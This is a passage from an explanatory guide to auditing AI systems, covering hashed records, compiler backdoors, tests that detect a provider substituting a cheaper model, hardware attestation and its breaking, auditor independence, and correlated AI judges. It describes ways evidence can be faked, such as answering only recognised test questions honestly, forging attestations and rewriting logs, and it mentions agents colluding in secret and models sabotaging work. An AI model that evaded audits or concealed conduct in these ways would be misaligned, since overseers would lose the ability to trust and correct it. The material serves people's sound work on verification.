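But a hash doesn't always hide what it covers. Valsorda points out that anyone can hash a list of likely email addresses and look for matches. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this, as it did for the evaluation plan. When the builder deletes a record, it deletes the random value too. After that, an auditor who finds a surviving copy of the record without the value can't match it to the hash.

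It is unclear whether this satisfies European law. According to PPC Land, the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) accept salted or keyed hashes (hashes that include a random value or a secret key) as one way to reduce the risk when a builder can't avoid putting personal data on a blockchain. They also warn that even the best current encryption will eventually fail if the blockchain lasts indefinitely. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the guidelines don't resolve when hashing makes data anonymous. In August 2026, Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026) reported that the board was consulting on separate draft guidelines about anonymisation.

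A builder can reduce the risk by publishing only the Merkle root and keeping the individual hashes in its own storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* does this, and also encrypts each record with a separate key so that the builder can erase a record by destroying keys. Destroying the record's key isn't enough, because the software can derive it again from the batch key, and can derive the batch key from a master secret. To erase the record, the builder has to destroy both keys and replace the master secret, or delete every copy of the encrypted record.

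Once a record is deleted, its hash can show only that something existed at that place in the log by a certain date. An auditor can no longer check any claim that depends on the record's contents. The developer should therefore let the auditor read the record before deleting it, if the law allows, and log who deleted it and why.

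## Checking that the system examined is the system in use

A timestamped hash can prove which program or model an auditor examined, but customers may be using a different one. Programmers faced this problem long before AI. People write and review *source code*, while the computer runs a *binary*, the machine instructions that a program called a *compiler* produces from the source. An auditor who reads only the source therefore has to trust that the compiler translated it faithfully.

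### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler can put a back door into a program whose source code is clean. Thompson altered a compiler for the C programming language so that when it compiled the login program of the Unix operating system, it added code that accepted a secret password for any account. When it compiled its own clean source code, it added both this alteration and the one that copied the alterations into the new compiler.

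Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary as the official compiler, and removed the alterations from the source. After that, compiling the clean source still produced an altered compiler, which put the back door into every new copy of the login program. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the attack on another group at Bell Labs and that nobody ever detected it.

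A *reproducible build* is a process that gives exactly the same binary every time. The builder gives the auditor the source, the compiler version and all the settings. The auditor compiles the source on a separate machine and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the binary in use. This takes preparation, because a date stored in the binary, a random number or a different library can change the result. The comparison doesn't catch Thompson's attack, because if the builder and the auditor use the same altered compiler, both binaries contain the same back door and the hashes match.

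Wheeler's method, *diverse double-compiling*, adds an unrelated compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source S and the unrelated compiler T.

1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the process isn't repeatable and the later comparison can't work.
2. Compile S with T to get a new compiler, B. Its instructions differ from A's because T translates differently, but B should behave as A does if S is really A's source.
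3. Compile S with B to get C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

If S is the true source of A, the compilers A and B do the same job, so they turn S into the same binary and C matches A. If A contains a hidden alteration, C won't match, because A took no part in steps 2 and 3 and couldn't pass the alteration on. T can contain back doors, as long as none of them affects this test in the same way. A match shows only that the source and the binary correspond, so somebody still has to read the source. Wheeler suggests that trusted organisations could run the test and publish the hashes, which would let a company keep its source private.

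### The parts of an AI system

Both methods can apply to an AI system's serving software, which loads the model and answers requests, because it is ordinary code. They don't extend to the weights. Training turns data and code into weights somewhat as a compiler turns source into a binary, but nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its training data, and repeating the training usually gives different weights.

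The system can also change while its weights stay the same. Suppose an auditor examined the invoicing agent in March and the client is still using it in June. The table lists hypothetical changes that would make the March findings unreliable.

| Part | Change since March | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The builder serves a compressed version that needs less memory | Hash of the weights the server loaded |
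| Prompt | The line "ask before changing a test" has gone | Full requests to the model, as logged by a proxy |
| Tools | The agent can now send email | The list of tools in the same requests |
| Filters | A filter that stopped the agent from reading customer data is off | The filter's version and settings, and its response to test cases |
| Serving software | The software picks the model's words more randomly | Hash of the software, and its settings |

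An audit report should therefore identify all five parts, by hash where possible. If it names only "the model", the builder can change the other four parts without contradicting the report.

### Hashes and signatures on weights

Weights are files, so builders can hash, anchor and sign them like any other record. An anchored hash identifies the file that the auditor tested, and it doesn't reveal the weights. A signature lets customers who download the model detect whether someone else has altered their copy.

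A valid signature on a file of model weights doesn't show that a server has loaded that file. A developer can keep the signed weights on disk and serve customers with different ones, or sign two versions and have the auditor test the safer one. An old version with a known fault also keeps its valid signature.

Harmless changes can cause mismatches too. Builders often *quantise* a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. The quantised file has a different hash and may behave slightly differently, so the auditor has to test it separately or get evidence of how the builder made it from the original.

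### Rerunning an evaluation

If the auditor can't inspect the server, the system's behaviour is the main evidence left. Suppose a builder claims that its model answered 71% of 500 test questions correctly, and the auditor's rerun gives 68%. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the claimed score has a standard error of √(0.71 × 0.29 / 500), or about 2 percentage points, and the rerun's is about the same. If the two runs used separate samples, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points. A gap of 3 points or more would then occur by chance about 30% of the time, so the rerun doesn't refute the claim.

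When both runs use the same 500 questions, comparing them question by question makes the test more sensitive, because the difficulty of the sample no longer matters. The builder's run had 355 correct answers and the auditor's had 340, but very different patterns of right and wrong answers could produce that gap of 15.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only in the builder's run | 20 | 60 |
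| Correct only in the auditor's run | 5 | 45 |
| Standard error of the 3-point gap | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven, if the same system produced both runs | 0.4% | 17% |

If the same system produced both runs, a question whose result changed was equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Pattern 1 is as unusual as 20 heads or 20 tails in 25 tosses, so something probably differed between the runs. Pattern 2 is not unusual. The two totals can't distinguish these patterns, so the builder has to hand over the result for every question.

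Even pattern 1 doesn't prove that the builder substituted a weaker model. The prompt or the scoring may have differed, or the builder may have run the test ten times and published the best score. An auditor can allow for chance by running the test several times, but needs the builder's prompts and scoring code to rule out differences in prompting or scoring.

Scoring rules can change a model's test result more than chance does. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested a quantised version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on three computing set-ups, using 500 questions from a general-knowledge test. It scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6%, and they attribute the small differences to randomness in how the software picked tokens. But the first score would have been 57.4% if they had left out the answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

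### Why the same model gives different answers

The serving software normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but the answers can still vary.

Computers round numbers, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Most of these differences are harmless, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token.

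Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the order of operations. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, got bit-for-bit identical results by processing one response at a time with software that always calculates in the same order. This is practical for an audit of a few hundred responses, but it would be expensive for a busy service because servers save a lot of money by processing requests together.

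Other methods allow small differences within a tolerance. In one approach, a cooperating provider sends a compact summary of the model's internal calculations with each response. The auditor runs the returned text through the claimed model and compares the numbers. Since the auditor reuses the provider's tokens instead of generating new ones, an early rounding difference can't lead to a different answer. Mei and colleagues cite several methods for verifying a provider's calculations despite rounding, including TOPLOC and DiFR, both from 2025. TOPLOC uses a special hash that, unlike an ordinary one, is meant to match when the numbers are close.

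These methods can show which model produced the responses the auditor checks. They need the provider's cooperation, and usually someone with access to the weights has to repeat the calculation.

### Tests for a substituted model

A provider that doesn't cooperate may be serving a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, say the motive is to cut computing costs, though a provider may also redirect requests because the advertised model is overloaded. They warn that a dishonest provider can recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model, or mix responses from the two models to hide the change.

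*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each a particular model offered by one of three services, by *fingerprinting*, which means sending specially chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.8%) failed the test, and three more gave answers noticeably unlike the official model's.

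On a medical exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three shadow services. Customers weren't getting the official performance, but a badly run service could lower the score without substituting another model. Zhang and colleagues also stress that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and that passing a check doesn't show which model will answer later requests.

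Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that fingerprinting also misses quantised versions of the same model. Their test checks whether a provider's response looks like a typical draw from responses that the auditor generates with the claimed model.

Honest providers make all such tests harder because they use different temperatures, add default system prompts or discourage repeated words. An auditor who treats every difference as substitution will accuse honest providers. Mei and colleagues designed API-TAIL to tolerate these differences and still catch a provider that answers only some requests with a cheaper model:

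1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs each response through a local copy of the claimed model.
2. For each token, the program computes the *surprise*, −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the claimed model gave that token. It also computes the average surprise *H* and the variance *σ*² that the model's own choices would produce at that point.
3. The response's score is *z* = Σ(surprise − *H*) / √Σ*σ*², summed over its tokens. A high score means that the claimed model would rarely have written this text.
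4. The program finds the single temperature that brings the scores as a group closest to zero. This absorbs most differences that affect all the responses alike.
5. It counts the responses that still score above 3. If the count exceeds a threshold, the auditor flags the provider.

If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about one response in 740 would exceed 3. Scores from legitimate configurations don't follow it exactly, so the researchers ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 of these configurations and set thresholds of 5 to 8 responses out of 200. They then simulated audits in which a substitute model wrote 10% of the responses.

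| Advertised model | Substitute | Flagged, short responses | Flagged, long responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
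| Gemma-4-31B | Related model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test is good at detecting a substitute from another model family, but it can miss the previous release of the same model. On long responses from the developer's platform, it flagged the older release in at most 7% of audits, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the responses replaced. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the provider has upgraded to the version it advertises.

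On 26 endpoints the researchers classed as honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% and usually far lower. They based this classification on the providers' descriptions and a short check of the temperature setting, so nobody independently confirmed which model those endpoints served. When they calibrated two earlier tests, including the one by Zhu and colleagues, to tolerate the same honest differences, neither detected 10% substitution in the main short-response comparisons.

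An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and used two to eight minutes of time on one graphics processor (GPU). But it requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can audit only models whose weights are public. For a closed model, an auditor could save many responses during the evaluation, then send the same prompts to the public service and test whether the two sets of responses differ statistically. Using ordinary customer accounts and questions would make the test harder to recognise.

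Auditors also need to interpret a flag, because it doesn't necessarily mean that the provider is serving another model. The test flagged one provider in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% with long ones, but that provider openly adds its own system prompt and may have been serving the same model. The flag is still useful to an auditor who approved the system without that prompt.

### Remote attestation in Apple's cloud

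*Remote attestation* tries to answer the question directly, with a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the check works as follows:

1. The server's hardware takes *measurements*, which are hashes of the software it loads, and allows only code that Apple has signed.
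2. The server presents a signed statement of these measurements, together with a public key for encrypting requests to it.
3. The user's device checks the server's certificate and looks for the measurements in a public append-only log of Apple's releases.
4. If they match, the device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The user's device makes this check before every request, so Apple can't show researchers one version and serve another that isn't in the log. Apple publishes the software itself for inspection within 90 days of the log entry, or sooner if an update becomes available. Until it does, devices may trust a release that no outsider has been able to examine.

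Users still have to trust Apple. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, notes that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. As part of its defence, Apple has several of its teams check the server hardware while an outside observer watches, and it has commissioned an independent examination of its controls over the system that sets up the servers.

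In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced an extension to Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. For components there that could leak user data, attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, so an auditor should check which were active on the date being audited.

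The system's privacy protections limit its use as a source of records. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it and have no general-purpose log. An auditor could establish which software was running on a given date but couldn't look up what the model told a particular user.

Attestation also doesn't show that software is safe, so experts have to examine the software itself. NCC Group (2025) reviewed Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, at Google's request. The architecture review took 21 person-days, and a security assessment of one software library and how it sets up attested connections took another 20.

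### An attested evaluation

Schnabl and colleagues used attestation to link an evaluation to the model customers use. Their design relies on an *enclave*, a protected part of a computer whose memory the operator isn't supposed to be able to read or change.

1. The enclave starts from published software and proves this by attestation.
2. The builder sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so neither party sees the other's secrets.
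3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement with the hashes of the weights, the test code and the questions, as well as the score. It publishes this statement in a public log.
4. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks that the weights have the same hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and its score.

Step 4 establishes that the system examined is the system in use. Without it, a builder could follow steps 1 to 3 honestly and still serve customers a different system. Ghanem and Al-Bander give records from attested execution their highest grade for resistance to tampering, but a signed score still covers only the questions in the test.

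The prototype ran on Amazon's enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. That made it very slow.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, according to the prices Schnabl and colleagues give. The ratio they report, 21.7, fits the ordinary processor instead. They expect a version with attested GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. The enclave accounts for only a small part of the slowdown, since the ordinary processor was almost as slow.

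The memory limit also forced them to test a quantised model. The enclave can attest that it made this version from the original weights, but not that the two behave alike. The full-precision model scored 58.9% on the GPU, against 51.4% for the quantised one in the enclave, though the set-ups differed in how much text the model could take in. The customer should therefore use the quantised version too, or treat its score as an approximation of the full-precision model's.

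Everyone involved has to trust the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon. Running the same evaluation on hardware from several vendors would let each reader choose which attestation to believe. But it would also give attackers more places to steal the weights, because they would need to break only one enclave.

The processor doesn't measure weights that load after the machine starts, so they need a separate check. Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture* describes a commercial service that puts a hash of the weights in its published configuration. The enclave then rejects any weights that don't match the hash.

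### When the builder owns the hardware

An attestation is reliable only if the key in the chip stays secret. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract such a key from an Intel server that still had fully trusted status. With the key, they could sign false attestations for software running outside any enclave. They also passed NVIDIA's check for protected GPUs while running the work on unprotected ones.

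The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD treat such attacks as out of scope for their products' protections. That may be reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server, because the cloud company guards the building. But in an audit, the developer may own the machine and have a reason to fake the result. The auditor should then require the evaluation to run in a data centre that the developer doesn't control, and accept attestations only from listed processors there. Apple's extension to Google's data centres uses such a list, an append-only ledger of all approved hardware.

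Chuang and colleagues expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the memory encryption in current processors. An attestation from a machine on the developer's premises is therefore closer to a claim by the developer than to an independent record.

### Proofs about training and computing

Attestation covers a system while it runs, but some claims are about how the builder made it, for example that the training data contained no medical records. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. In principle, a builder could use one to prove facts about secret weights or data without trusting a hardware vendor. The method is currently too slow for most large models. Schnabl and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers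 as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, and training takes far more computation than answering a question.

Checking only parts of the training takes less computation. The developer submits hashes of the training data and of the weights saved at regular intervals. The auditor later reruns a few randomly chosen segments and checks whether each produces the next saved weights. Because of rounding differences, the auditor has to accept an approximate match, which leaves some room for cheating. The auditor also needs access to the data and to similar hardware, and any segments that aren't rerun remain unchecked.

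Success would show that the lodged data could have produced these weights by the stated steps. To support the claim about medical records, someone would still have to search the data for them, and the hashes would have to cover all of the training from its random starting point. If the builder started from an existing model, medical records could have entered through that model's training.

Such a check gives only a minimum for the computing power a builder used. The stretches add up to a known amount of work, but the builder may have trained other models without lodging anything. To verify a claim that a company stayed below a computing limit, the auditor needs a complete list of the company's chips and what each one did, and has to start from suppliers' invoices and cloud providers' records, as with OpenAI's 20% pledge.

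## Judging the auditor's independence and access

Few customers can rerun part of a model's training or verify an attestation themselves, so most will rely on an auditor's report. Almost any such report can describe its auditor as independent. For example, a UK government risk toolkit published in September 2026 suggests that public-sector teams use testers who are "independent from the AI project team". As Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it doesn't specify how independent. Either a colleague from another department or a regulator might qualify.

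### Grading independence from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on who controls the auditor, who could have altered the evidence without detection, and whether the auditor's AI tools and the audited system share components that could fail in both.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
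| 0 | The agent or its operators, who review their own work | The model, prompts, safety filters, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | The same managers, because the auditor is a second team under them | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider, because the evidence is the provider's logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud host | The provider, but only by inventing a record before it enters a signed log with outside witnesses |
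| 3 | A body that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets its data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware that produced the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose the builder of the invoicing agent hires an outside firm, and the firm uses an AI agent with the same model and tools as the invoicing agent to read the builder's logs. The audit gets 2 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0. If the firm switches to another vendor's model and its own tools, the overall grade rises to 1. If the client then appoints and pays the firm, and the firm has enforceable access, the control grade rises to 3, but the overall grade stays at 1 because the builder can still rewrite the logs.

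Someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness, such as an auditor who fears losing the contract, a blind spot shared by both models, or an editable log. Averaging the grades would hide such a weakness. Grades of 3, 3 and 0 average 2, but a regulator's auditor who reads only the agent's own account has very little evidence.

Using the lowest grade as the overall grade discards information, and a 1 for control isn't necessarily as bad as a 1 for evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander tested their rule in a numerical model, where audits with an overall grade of 1 found between 0% and 51.6% of the faults in whichever category they handled worst. They therefore require audit reports to publish all three grades.

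If a vendor won't disclose which model or tools it uses, the audit can get at most 1 for shared components. Without this cap, a vendor could improve the grade by withholding that information. The verification company that monitored 3,413 public addresses has graded its own published records at 2 for both control and evidence. The assessment notes that a grade a company gives itself rates 0 for control.

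The evidence scale suits logs better than other records. Taken literally, the grading procedure gives a 0 to an unsigned bank statement that the auditor got directly from the bank, even though the builder can't alter it. For such a record, an auditor should base the grade on who could have changed it and explain the reasoning.

### Why nine AI auditors may count as two

An auditor with thousands of transcripts to read may have several AI models judge them and take a majority vote. If the models make the same mistakes, the extra votes add little. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling for the effective number of auditors:

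effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of auditors and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *ρ* is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the auditors go wrong on exactly the same cases. Nine AI judges with a correlation of 0.5 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent votes. A hundred such judges would provide 1.98, and no number of them would provide more than two.

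In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander round this to two, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

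The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about one time in eleven. Five models provided 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added only 0.22.

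Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most of the 100 people didn't choose, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed. Comparing sentences also differs from reading an agent's logs. But Kohli found between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes on other tasks too, including one in which models picked the better of two answers. An auditor can measure how correlated the models' errors are in a particular audit by planting known faults in a set of records and counting how often the models miss the same ones.

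Adding a different kind of check helps more than adding more models. A program that compares every delivery in the mail gateway's log with the grant log doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and neither does a person who repeats the check by hand. Different checkers can still fail on the same hard cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

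### A modelled detection rate of 5.9%

Ghanem and Al-Bander also estimate what a conventional internal audit would find. In their example, a company's AI agent matches purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts. An internal audit team has a second agent from the same model family repeat the matching, using the provider's logs. The estimate covers only faults that the first agent missed.

The calculation assumes that 90% of the misses by the first agent have a cause that makes the second agent miss them too, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of the first agent's misses. It also assumes that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds. Multiplying 9.9% by 0.6 gives 5.9%.

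That figure applies to a hidden instruction in a supplier's note and to a duplicate invoice with altered payment details. The model's figure is zero for two other faults, an operator rewriting the log and a secret arrangement between the two agents, because the model assumes that provider logs can't reveal either.

The 5.9% comes from a model, not from a real audit. When the researchers varied the first value from 80% to 95% and the second from 40% to 80%, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. They warn against quoting such figures as expected detection rates. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves.

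The model is more useful for comparing arrangements. In it, an outside firm that used the audited agent's model family found 8.9% of faults in its worst category, while an internal team with unrelated tools and attested records found 51.6%. The internal team's figure falls to 30.6% under a less favourable assumption about the unrelated tools. A buyer hiring an outside auditor should therefore also ask which AI models the auditor will use. An internal team is still risky, because managers who suppress every finding would reduce its figure to zero.

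### What a whole-company audit covers

An audit graded highly for independence can still examine the wrong thing, or too little of it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, covers what auditors should examine and how deeply. Its lead author works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes such audits. Several co-authors work for organisations that might carry them out, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the market they recommend.

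They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files
- theft of, or tampering with, models and data
- harm that develops as people use AI, such as emotional dependence

For each kind, auditors would examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Governance includes who can approve a release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether they feel able to raise problems.

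The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate finding about one system can give a false impression of the rest. A company's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal research model has wider permissions and fewer safeguards. The product may change after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm as part of an agent that uses many tools. A company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

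These are good reasons to look beyond a single model, but a conclusion about a whole company is harder to check. There is no clear rule for deciding whether "the company's risk is currently low" is true, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on detailed enough criteria for such audits. An auditor can use the broad review to find where the risks are, then restate the most important assurances as claims that can be audited.

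### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) to show how much a reader can rely on an audit. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system through an API, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | The auditor found no glaring problem, but relied heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–600,000 |
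| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to the workings of important models; computing records; safety documents; interviews across the company | Months | The company did what it said in the areas sampled, unless it was actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine anything | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
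| AAL-4, very high | The same, with attested hardware, tamper-evident logs throughout, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to deceive | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if major investment began soon.

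So the levels that are practical now don't protect a reader who suspects the company of lying. But an auditor with no access to the model can still give that reader a reliable answer on a narrow claim, such as Zhao's claim about the March emails. The levels matter more for claims that no outside record covers, such as the claim that a company is not using an undisclosed model internally.

Access and evidence also need to be assessed separately. An auditor with full access to the weights and every internal log still scores only 1 for evidence on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale if the company could have edited the logs.

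### Pilots and promises

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. In December 2025, several evaluators, including METR and AVERI, formed the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the findings.

Outside access grew in 2026. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident that summer, which had its own terms, used about 1,300 agent transcripts with their raw reasoning. That is deeper access to records than AAL-1 describes, but the investigation covered one incident, not OpenAI as a whole.

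On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify any slowdown. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that evaluators at Anthropic would get access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Later that month, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) said that key AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations.

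Such commitments are not completed audits. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) argued that AI safety claims still depended entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they had chosen.

### Who pays the auditor

Most outside auditors of algorithms work for the company they audit, so they can score at most 2 for control. A contract can make the fee independent of the findings, but the auditor may still want to be hired again next year. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore had a large income to protect, and it sometimes audited arrangements it had helped design.

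Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for about a decade. Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard and Enron as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

However, having someone else pay EY might not have been enough to expose Wirecard. The Financial Times reported that month that EY had gone more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly about money Wirecard claimed to hold there. EY had relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. A direct answer from the bank could have exposed the problem years earlier. An AI auditor makes the same mistake by accepting a developer's spreadsheet of cloud usage without ever contacting the cloud provider.

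Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers. An insurer loses money if an auditor underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to want accurate findings, though it may care less about harms its policies exclude. There is little evidence about which arrangement works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't choose one, but they asked for progress by the end of 2026. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a clearinghouse to handle the accreditation, funding and independence of evaluators.

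Until such a system exists, a reader can check how much of the auditor's income comes from the audited company. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of annual fees as a warning sign. AI auditors may find that limit hard to meet, because so few companies develop the most capable models. The reader should also check whether the auditor consults for the company, owns shares in it, or has recently worked or been promised a job there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in a company they audit, but would let its recent employees do narrow technical work under another person's lead.

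The company can also pressure an auditor by controlling access to its models. An auditor who publishes harsh findings may not get to test the next model. A contract can reduce this risk by guaranteeing access for a fixed period, whatever the auditor finds.

### Auditors inside the company

Auditors who work alongside a company's staff may gradually adopt its point of view. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors would join the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who had almost become their friends. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

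Brundage and colleagues describe a more extreme case at Boeing, where its employees certified parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Evaluators at Anthropic would at least come from outside the company, so their careers would depend on it less.

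Chiodo argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Keeping auditors away from staff is therefore not a good solution. A company can let auditors question its staff freely but limit how long each auditor stays, and a second team that works elsewhere can repeat part of the audit.

### Who may publish the findings

Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to make such redactions has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects political and commercial interests to determine what the company removes.

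Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a report might describe a working attack on the company's servers. The danger is that only the company knows what it removed. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report partly solved this problem, because METR read the full version and could tell the public whether the redactions in the published one were reasonable.

An audit contract can let the auditor publish the overall conclusion without the company's approval, require a stated reason for each redaction, and require the auditor to report whether the redacted material would change a reader's view. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators, publishing a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and sending disputes about redactions to arbitration.

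Confidentiality terms can also hide the limits of an audit. Most developers negotiate separate, confidential contracts with their evaluators, and some don't name the evaluators. So a reader of the published results may not know that the evaluator had only three days or couldn't see the model's reasoning. The auditor should keep the right to disclose the time allowed, the access given and any request the company refused.

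Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. This discourages companies from hiding records, but under Zhao's rules the claim being audited normally stays undecidable. The auditor can report the refusal as a separate finding against the company, as it can with a lost log.

### The case against deep access

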